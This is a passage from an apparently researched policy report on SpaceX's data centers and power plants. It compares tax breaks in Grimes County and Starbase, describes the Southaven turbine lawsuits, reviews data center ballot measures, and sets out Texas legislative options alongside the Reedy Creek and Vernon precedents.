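| $119 billion, the full plan | $68.4 billion | $0.03 |

Cameron County's rate, for comparison, is about 42 cents. Grimes County would do well if SpaceX built only the minimum, but would give up most of the tax if the company built what it has announced. As at Starbase, the gap would narrow if the equipment lost value or the tax rate fell.

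SpaceX's supporters can reasonably answer that a fixed payment protects the county from some of the risk. The company acknowledged in its stock market filing that Terafab might be late or never achieve its goals. County Judge Joe Fauth called the money "guaranteed", although KEDT's total assumes that SpaceX meets its investment requirements. Musk argued that ordinary property tax on such expensive equipment would put the plant at a disadvantage against chip makers in other countries.

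The county had hired an outside attorney, Mike Dixon, to negotiate with SpaceX, and residents learned the main terms before the vote or at the meeting. The public knows less about Starbase's proposed deal. But SpaceX can win a full exemption from officials it does not employ, though it can also lose, as it did in Cameron County five months later.

### How SpaceX powered its data centers around Memphis

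The company's existing data centers are a better comparison for the power plant. xAI opened the first, Colossus, in 2024 in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The second, Colossus 2, is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, and its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Southaven residents live with exhaust from a plant that sends its electricity to Tennessee.

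It is unclear which elected officials, if any, had to approve the Memphis sites. Environmental regulators made the most important decisions about the turbines. The Shelby County Health Department approved 15 turbines in Memphis in July 2025, about a year after the company began running turbines there.

That same month, Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it could run turbines in Southaven without air permits. The department considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Mississippi's regulators, like Grimes County's commissioners, do not work for the company, but they excused it from air permits, the main safeguard for people nearby.

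The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI installed the turbines between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a capacity of 495 megawatts. By July, Gaffney reports, state regulators had counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Their combined capacity was about 1,775 megawatts, well over twice that of the turbines in SpaceX's Texas filing.

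(Some coverage gives a count of 35 turbines, which probably belongs to the original site in Memphis. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the NAACP's lawyers using that number for "the Colossus site" and 27 for Southaven.)

Neighbors describe the noise as constant. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, told Gaffney that the turbines keep her children awake at night and that she doubts the family could afford to move. A $7 million sound wall has done little to help. Southaven residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise, arguing that it lowers their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

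A permit can make a large difference to pollution. The NAACP estimates that the 27 Southaven turbines in its complaint could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. Per megawatt of capacity, that is about ten times the limit in SpaceX's Texas permit, which allows 248.86 tons from 748 megawatts. This compares the plaintiffs' estimate with a legal cap that SpaceX still has to meet. But neighbors of the Starbase plant have an enforceable limit, which people in Southaven did not have when the first turbines arrived.

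### The Southaven lawsuits and the remaining turbines

The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. It asked the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

In June the US Department of Justice sided with the company and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the power supply for Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary AI models capable of supporting national security work. The court refused on 19 October. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the NAACP, describes citizen lawsuits as a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act.

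On 30 October Judge Debra M. Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. xAI argued that it had relied on the state's advice, but she held that the advice did not bind the court. The case can go ahead, but she has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

The ruling weakens SpaceX's argument that it could run temporary turbines in Texas for up to a year without a permit. It does not bind Texas courts, and it depends partly on Mississippi's rules. But appeals from federal courts in Mississippi and Texas both go to the Fifth Circuit, so an appeal in the Southaven case could produce a decision relevant to Starbase.

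SpaceX had already agreed to remove the turbines by the time of the ruling. It reached the agreement with Mississippi's environmental regulator at the end of July (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said the removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*) and set July 2027 as the end date (Rhodes, 2026, *SpaceX Sets July 2027 Removal For 69 Luddites Gas Turbines*). Regulators had allowed each turbine to stay for less than 12 months, but under this schedule they were letting some stay for nearly two years.

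SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reports that SpaceX had shut off 11 of the 69 temporary turbines by 31 August. That left about 58, the last public count. SpaceX announced the shutdowns itself and said it would keep removing turbines, according to Bennett's *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (2026). The number in December is probably lower, but SpaceX does not seem to have published a newer figure.

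The company plans to replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Rhodes lists the smallest turbine at 16.48 megawatts, the same rating as each of 18 temporary turbines in the Texas filing. SpaceX may be using the same model for both projects.

The lawsuits have not stopped the expansion, and neighbors can struggle to find out what SpaceX is building even in a city it does not control. In the week before the November election, Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven, one due to open by the end of November and the other in December. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reports that his news outlet had asked SpaceX, eight city officials and the state regulator to confirm one of them before the announcement, and that none provided an answer.

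### Hill County's moratorium

Hill County, in North Texas, tried to pause data centers on unincorporated land and gave up after about three weeks. On 12 May 2026 it adopted a moratorium of up to one year, apparently the first by any Texas county. A developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court on 27 May, seeking $100 million in damages. The company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a data center, Goldenstein reports. RCM Hill argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers" and that the delay could keep the company from qualifying for a grid connection.

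On 4 June the county's commissioners voted unanimously to end the moratorium. They replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers. County Judge Shane Brassell thought the checklist was legally sounder because it drew on existing state laws.

No judge had ruled on the moratorium, so the case did not settle what a Texas county may do. But the county had no general zoning power, and a small county has to consider what it would owe if it lost. The commissioners backed down quickly, which suggests that they did not expect to win or that the county could not afford to fight the case.

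Brassell still considered the moratorium a success. He said some of the less honest developers had left the county, and officials had used the time to learn about projects they had not known existed. A county can discourage some developers by delaying them, but this is much less likely to work on SpaceX, which has the money to wait or sue.

### What voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballots

The widely repeated claim that data centers lost 40 of 41 votes is accurate for local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the count to Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, and to results that CNBC gathered. Many of the measures, though, were not about a particular data center.

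The 41 measures were in ten states. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names eight of the states, which together had 34 of the measures. Texas is not among the eight. The questions varied widely:

- **Ohio (21 measures):** Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright.
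- **Illinois (7):** Some communities backed moratoriums or other restrictions. Others voted no on advisory questions about whether to welcome data centers.
- **California and Florida (1 each):** Voters approved bans.
- **Nevada (1):** Voters refused to allow data centers in an area called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.
- **New Jersey (1):** Voters opposed data centers in an advisory question.
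- **Wisconsin (1):** Voters required public approval for development costing more than $450 million.
- **North Dakota (1):** Voters in Harwood rejected extra reviews of large industrial projects.

Harwood was the one exception, but its vote is weak evidence of support for data centers. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required independent technical reviews and public hearings for future projects. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

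Other counts differ because they cover different periods or use different rules. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes Fortune's figure of 45 measures in the election, again with one exception. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) counts every vote of the year up to 13 November and finds that 46 of the 47 limited data centers. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes only questions directly about data centers and voter-approval rules written to stop a data center.

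All of the counts show opposition, but they are not a fair sample of American towns. Residents often get a measure onto the ballot because they already oppose a project, so places with little opposition hold fewer votes. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, which is better evidence of general opinion, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, but Starbase's residents could not recall their own officials.

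### Public votes on tax breaks

The closest comparison to Starbase's tax break is a vote in Clarksville, Arkansas. The city council had authorized up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by the company Serverfarm, along with agreements for payments in place of taxes. Residents collected 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances, enough to force a public vote. On 1 December voters approved the bonds (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was about financing a project that Serverfarm had started building earlier in the year.

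Clarksville's two measures bring the year's total to 46 out of 49. McCauley also lists a December 8 vote on a moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and a December 15 vote on a ban on large data centers in Mandan, North Dakota.

In many places, residents cannot demand a vote on a tax break. Opponents of a data center in Independence, Missouri, filed a referendum petition against the city's incentives, but a judge ruled in March 2026 that the ordinance was not open to a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by 2,710 votes to 1,371 to require public approval for any tax district that finances development above $10 million.

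Starbase's residents could not use either method, nor could residents of other small Texas cities where no company is in charge. Starbase differs from those cities in its voters, who would probably side with SpaceX in a public vote.

### How Starbase compares with other places in Texas

On unincorporated land, SpaceX would have faced neither zoning nor city property tax. A full abatement from Starbase would therefore leave the company in roughly the same tax position, unless the Chapter 380 agreement added grants or services. Control of Starbase matters more when the alternative is an independent city like Brownsville, which could have refused to let the company build.

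In the table, an ordinary Texas city is one whose governing body the applicant does not control.

| Step | Starbase | Ordinary Texas city | Unincorporated county land | Does control of the city affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Three commissioners decide, and two work for SpaceX | An independent council decides and can refuse, as San Marcos did | The county has no general zoning power | **Yes**, compared with another city. On county land there is usually nothing to refuse |
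| Tax break | The commissioners can waive only the city's tax | The council can waive only the city's tax | There is no city tax. The county decides on its own, as Grimes County did | **Yes** for city tax. **No** for county and school taxes |
| Air permit | TCEQ decides | TCEQ decides | TCEQ decides | **No** |
| Power | SpaceX generates its own or joins ERCOT's queue | The same, though some cities own the local electric utility | The same | **Mostly no** |
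| Public vote | Residents elect the commissioners but have no recall or petition vote. Most have ties to SpaceX | Some home-rule charters allow recalls and petition votes. Small general-law cities have neither | Residents elect the commissioners court but generally cannot force a vote on a project | **Yes**, because SpaceX's employees and their households dominate the electorate. The lack of a petition vote comes from state law |

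## What the governor and legislature could still change

Starbase's commissioners are due to vote on a city tax break on 9 December, 34 days before the Texas Legislature convenes and 41 days before Gina Hinojosa becomes governor. Hinojosa has promised to halt data center approvals until lawmakers protect residents, and members of both parties have filed bills against the industry's tax breaks. If the city's tax break is signed on the day of the vote, a new law would probably come too late to undo it. The state has more power over approvals SpaceX does not yet have, especially the air permit for its fuel cells.

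### The calendar

- **9 December 2026:** Starbase holds its hearing and vote.
- **10 December:** ERCOT aims to publish its findings on data centers that want to join the grid. State utility regulators plan to discuss them a week later, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.
- **12 January 2027:** The legislature convenes.
- **19 January:** Hinojosa takes office.
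- **12 March:** The first 60 days of the session end. Until then, lawmakers can generally pass only bills on subjects the governor has declared emergencies.
- **31 May:** The session ends.
- **1 September:** Most new laws take effect.

A bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it if two-thirds of each chamber, or 21 senators and 100 representatives, vote for it. If Hinojosa declared data centers an emergency subject, such a bill could become law by late winter. Without that support, SpaceX would have almost nine months after the city's vote before the new law took effect.

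### What Hinojosa can do on her own

Hinojosa pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She told KTAB News it would cover "any new permits", Mesa reports. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, says it would last until lawmakers meet in January to pass protections. They will already be in session when she takes office, so the pause would have to continue until they passed something.

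The simplest method is a letter to TCEQ like the one Governor Greg Abbott sent in September. Such a letter works only if the agency cooperates, because TCEQ issues the permits and state law sets its procedures. TCEQ cooperated with Abbott's pause, but in October Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that the agency's automated system had still approved some construction permits. TCEQ suspended 17 of them and switched to paper applications. An applicant could also ask a court to order the agency to decide, though no data center company appears to have tried.

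An emergency order would be stronger. Gina Hinojosa's campaign argued in July that Abbott could use one to impose a moratorium immediately (*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Under the Texas Disaster Act, a governor who declares a disaster can issue orders with the force of law for 30 days at a time and renew the declaration. The act's definition of a disaster includes drought, air contamination and energy emergencies. But Hinojosa would have to show that data centers threatened widespread or severe damage, and SpaceX or another developer would almost certainly sue.

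*Gina Hinojosa Won't Be Able to Govern like Greg Abbott* (Miller, 2026) describes how Abbott used disaster declarations to govern large areas of state policy. Hinojosa has harshly criticized that record, which would make it awkward for her to do the same. State Representative Brian Harrison wants a special session to limit the governor's emergency powers before she takes office, according to CadNews' *Hinojosa vows to protect Texas citizens from data centers*. Only Abbott could call the session in time.

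Appointments would take longer to have an effect. On her first day, Hinojosa can choose which commissioner chairs TCEQ, and Guajardo (2026), in *What the Texas blue wave could mean*, reports that she could appoint at least two new commissioners, a majority of the three-member commission. The Senate must confirm them. She cannot dismiss Abbott's appointees, because the Texas constitution lets a governor remove only her own appointees, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, so unless one resigns, she may have to wait for a term to end.

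The fuel cells are the largest part of SpaceX's project that a permit pause could stop. If the company applied under the older standard permit and TCEQ does not object, it could start building after 28 December, three weeks before Hinojosa takes office. A decision on a case-by-case permit would probably come after she takes office.

SpaceX would need the governor's approval for a reduction in school taxes under JETI, and Hinojosa, whose party Musk spent heavily to defeat, could also refuse that. On the terms Texas LNG Brownsville expects, a reduction for the whole project would save SpaceX about $70 million in its first year, slightly more than the city tax on SpaceX's estimated valuation at Starbase's proposed 2025 rate.

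Hinojosa's position has softened somewhat since the election. She told CNN she does not hate data centers, and told Fox News she looked forward to working with Musk if it benefited Texans. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen, quoted by Mesa, thought Abbott's late permits had made an early deal between her and developers less likely.

### What only the legislature can do

In testimony to a Texas House committee in August, Public Citizen (2026) listed what a full moratorium would have to suspend. The governor could order some of these suspensions alone, but most probably need a statute.

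| What would stop | Could the governor order it alone? | Effect on SpaceX's project |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Only under an emergency order, if courts allowed it | Work on the site would stop |
| Land purchases and zoning changes | Only under an emergency order, if courts allowed it | Small, unless the site still needs zoning |
| Environmental permits, including those for on-site power plants | Yes, if TCEQ cooperates | Could delay the fuel cells |
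| State sales tax exemption | No | SpaceX would pay tax on equipment that now qualifies |
| New city and county tax breaks | No | Could block further local agreements |
| School tax limits under JETI | Yes, by refusing each application | Full school taxes |
| Grid connections | Partly, through state utility regulators | Little while the plant is off the grid |

In August, Gina Hinojosa's campaign dismissed Abbott's voluntary data center plan, saying "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws" (*Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott's Data Center Plan*, 2026). Other critics of Abbott made a similar argument that month, according to KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026).

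### The bills filed for 2027

On 9 November, the first day lawmakers could file bills, they filed three that Hiar and Webb connect to SpaceX's plans. None can advance until the session opens. Coverage of the bills gives their main purpose but not when they would take effect.

SB 36, by Senator Judith Zaffirini, a Democrat from Laredo, would stop counties and municipalities from offering tax abatements to data centers. Even if Starbase signs its agreement first, the bill could block new agreements for later phases of the project. It could also stop Cameron County from reversing its refusal. But if Starbase signs on 9 December, the county's 90-day window will close on 9 March. To take effect before then, SB 36 would need emergency status and a two-thirds vote.

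If the bill covered only Chapter 312 abatements, cities could still refund the tax through Chapter 380 grants. *S.B. No. 1754*, Birdwell's 2025 bill against tax breaks for renewable energy plants, proposed changing Chapter 380 as well. Even a ban covering both chapters would not stop Starbase from cutting its tax rate.

**HB 374** would make it harder for counties to sign nondisclosure agreements with data center companies. As Hiar and Webb describe it, the bill does not cover cities, so Starbase's commissioners could still sign one. It also seems unlikely to change the separate confidentiality rule in Chapter 312.

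A third bill, apparently HB 167, would end the sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity. It might cost SpaceX very little, because the company plans to generate its own. Depending on its wording, the bill might also tax the gas SpaceX burns.

A broader repeal has more support. Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, filed a bill to end the data center tax exemptions, citing an "unsustainable" loss of revenue (KRIS 6 News, *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions*, 2026). The state expects to lose $3.2 billion in sales tax over two years (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Analysts had predicted no significant cost when lawmakers created and expanded the exemption.

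Huffman's bill seems the most likely of all the bills to pass. Mesa counts 23 senators who support it, two more than the Senate needs for a law to take effect immediately. Democrats will control the House, and Hinojosa wants to end the subsidies. In June, even Abbott called for eliminating the exemption.

Repealing the state sales tax exemption could cost SpaceX more than losing the city tax break. The state's sales tax is 6.25 percent, so the exemption saves a qualifying company $62.5 million on every $1 billion spent on computers. Repeal would not normally tax equipment SpaceX had already bought, so the company has a reason to buy early. But Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*, expect lawmakers to target existing projects too.

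It is unclear whether SpaceX's project now qualifies for the exemption. The 20-year version requires a large data center to contract for at least 20 megawatts of transmission capacity, which could be difficult for a project that stays off the grid. A shorter version does not have this requirement.

Senator Charles Perry has filed another bill, which addresses water and how data centers affect communities, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). Statewide water limits would apply in Starbase even if the city's commissioners opposed them.

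Hinojosa wants further laws that would require licensed union labor, ban nondisclosure agreements and make developers show that households will not pay more for water or power. She also wants communities to have a say in where data centers go, but in Starbase, a law requiring consent from the host city would leave the decision with the same three commissioners. To give Brownsville's residents a say, lawmakers would have to require consent from the county or from neighbors within a certain distance.

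The legislature could also remove the exception in the conflict-of-interest law that lets Bobby Peden and Jordan Buss vote on SpaceX's agreements. It would then need to name a substitute decision-maker, because the remaining commissioner could not act alone. None of the bills described above appears to do this.

### Whether a signed tax break would survive

If Starbase signs the abatement on 9 December, a later law would probably leave it in place. The Texas constitution prohibits retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts, and the US Constitution also protects contracts from state laws. Courts can still uphold such a law after weighing its public purpose against the harm to the company, but they are usually skeptical when a government cancels its own promises to save money.

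Texas lawmakers have usually left existing tax agreements in place when changing the rules. Their 2017 ban on tax abatements for wind turbines near military airfields covered only agreements signed on or after 1 September that year. When an earlier program of school tax limits expired at the end of 2022, companies with existing agreements kept them.

Starbase could cancel the abatement if SpaceX broke its terms, or end it with the company's consent. A court could cancel it if the commissioners had approved it unlawfully, for example without the required conflict-of-interest affidavits. Lawmakers could also impose a new tax on data centers without changing the contract, though the Texas constitution forbids a state property tax.

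The Chapter 380 agreement may be less secure. If it makes future payments depend on the city's yearly budget, as many such agreements do, a later commission could stop paying without breaking the contract. An agreement that pledges specific revenue would protect SpaceX better.

### Whether the turbine permit would survive

A moratorium on new permits would not cancel the one TCEQ issued on 16 November for the 35 turbines. TCEQ can revoke an existing permit after notice and a hearing, but only on legal grounds, mainly that the holder broke the permit's conditions or obtained it by misrepresenting or withholding relevant facts.

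SpaceX could give TCEQ the first reason for revocation by exceeding its tight NOx limit, though fines are much more common. The second could arise if records showed that SpaceX had already planned the fuel cells as part of the same project when it registered the turbines. Opponents could then argue that it withheld a fact TCEQ needed, but there is no public evidence of that. They have a stronger argument that the turbines and fuel cells form one major source, because they would not have to prove what SpaceX intended.

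Hinojosa's appointees could rewrite the standard permit for future plants. Plants already registered can generally keep the old terms until they renew, normally after ten years. SpaceX will need a federal operating permit from TCEQ much sooner, but the plant can usually keep running while TCEQ considers the application, as long as it is complete and filed on time.

The legislature has more freedom than TCEQ because it can change the rules for plants that already have air permits. In 1999 Texas ordered old power plants, which had been exempt from modern permits, to halve their NOx emissions. Lawmakers could similarly require cleaner equipment at gas plants serving data centers and give the owners time to install it.

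### Building rights fixed at the date of application

Chapter 245 of the Local Government Code separately protects local permits. A city must generally judge all of a project's permit applications by the rules in force on the day the developer filed the first one. A development plan can also start this protection if it gives the city fair notice of the project. Exceptions include standard building and fire codes and rules to prevent imminent injury.

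At Starbase, the chapter could keep the current commissioners' choices in force after they leave office. If SpaceX has already filed a qualifying application, a future commission could not impose most new limits on lot coverage or building size. The date of any such filing therefore matters, and anyone can request the application from the city. The protection can lapse if a developer makes no progress on the project for several years, which seems unlikely here.

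Chapter 245 restricts local governments but not TCEQ, and the legislature can override it. Lawmakers repealed an earlier version in 1997, apparently by accident, and did not restore it until 1999. A law stopping construction that SpaceX had already begun would still raise constitutional questions, and the state might have to pay compensation. SpaceX's case would grow stronger as it spent more at the site in reliance on valid permits.

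### Florida and Disney's Reedy Creek district

Florida shows how far a state can go against a company-controlled local government. In 1967 its legislature created the Reedy Creek Improvement District for Disney, which was planning Walt Disney World on about 25,000 acres near Orlando. Landowners elected the board with one vote per acre, so Disney effectively chose its members. The district wrote its own building code, issued building permits, ran utilities and fire protection, and borrowed money. Its charter also allowed it to build a nuclear power plant, though it never did.

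Disney had largely governed itself through a special district for decades before Florida intervened for political reasons. In 2022 Disney publicly opposed a law, backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Lawmakers first voted to abolish the district, which raised fears that two counties would inherit about $1 billion of its debt. In February 2023 they decided to keep it, rename it and let the governor appoint its board. They also removed some of its powers, including its authority to build a nuclear plant.

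Days before that law passed, the outgoing board signed agreements protecting Disney's development rights for decades. The new board declared them void, partly because the old board had not given proper notice, and lawmakers then barred the district from honoring them. In a 2024 settlement, Disney accepted that the agreements were void, so no court decided whether the legislature could have canceled them. Starbase gave more than the required 30 days' notice of its hearing, so opponents would need to find a different defect.

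Disney had also sued in federal court, claiming that Florida was punishing it for its speech. A judge dismissed the case in January 2024, ruling in part that Disney could not challenge an otherwise valid law by pointing to lawmakers' motives. SpaceX might make a similar claim if Texas singled out Starbase. Musk spent about $224 million on Texas politics this election cycle, mostly to support Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton, according to Mesa, which cites figures from The New York Times.

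The takeover changed who governed the district but did not stop Disney from expanding. In June 2024 the new board approved an agreement under which the company could invest up to $17 billion there over the following decades.

Texas could not easily copy Florida's method. Florida's legislature had created Reedy Creek as a special district through a law that named it, and could rewrite that law. Starbase is an ordinary city that its residents formed under general law, and they elect its commissioners with one vote each. The Texas constitution largely forbids special laws governing a single city, so the legislature would have to change the rules for a reasonable class of cities.

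### California and the city of Vernon

Vernon, an industrial city just south of downtown Los Angeles, is closer to Starbase in form. It had 112 residents in the 2010 census and about 1,800 businesses. The city government owned most of the housing, so many voters rented from the government they were supposed to hold accountable. Vernon issued its own building permits and ran its own electric utility, which opened a 134-megawatt gas plant in 2005. It also proposed a plant of more than 900 megawatts but gave up in 2009, after years of opposition from neighbors. Vernon could not have approved that plant by itself, because California's Energy Commission licenses large gas plants through public proceedings.

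Corruption in Vernon prompted the state to act. A court had convicted the city's longtime mayor of voter fraud for living outside the city, and the city had paid some officials extraordinary salaries. John Pérez, the speaker of the State Assembly, introduced a bill aimed at Vernon that would dissolve cities with fewer than 150 residents unless their county chose to keep them. The Assembly passed it, but it failed in the Senate in August 2011. Business groups and unions had opposed it because they feared job losses.

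The threat still led Vernon to adopt term limits, cut officials' pay, hire an independent ethics adviser and promise about $60 million for projects in neighboring communities. Vernon also supported new housing that the city did not own. A 45-unit apartment building opened in 2015, and by the 2020 census Vernon had 222 residents.

Vernon's own officials dominated a city with many employers, whereas Starbase has one main employer. No public evidence suggests that Starbase's officials have committed similar crimes. A Texas bill copying California's population limit would not cover Starbase, which had about 500 residents when it incorporated. The housing reform is more relevant because homes with landlords other than SpaceX could give Starbase more voters who do not depend on the company.
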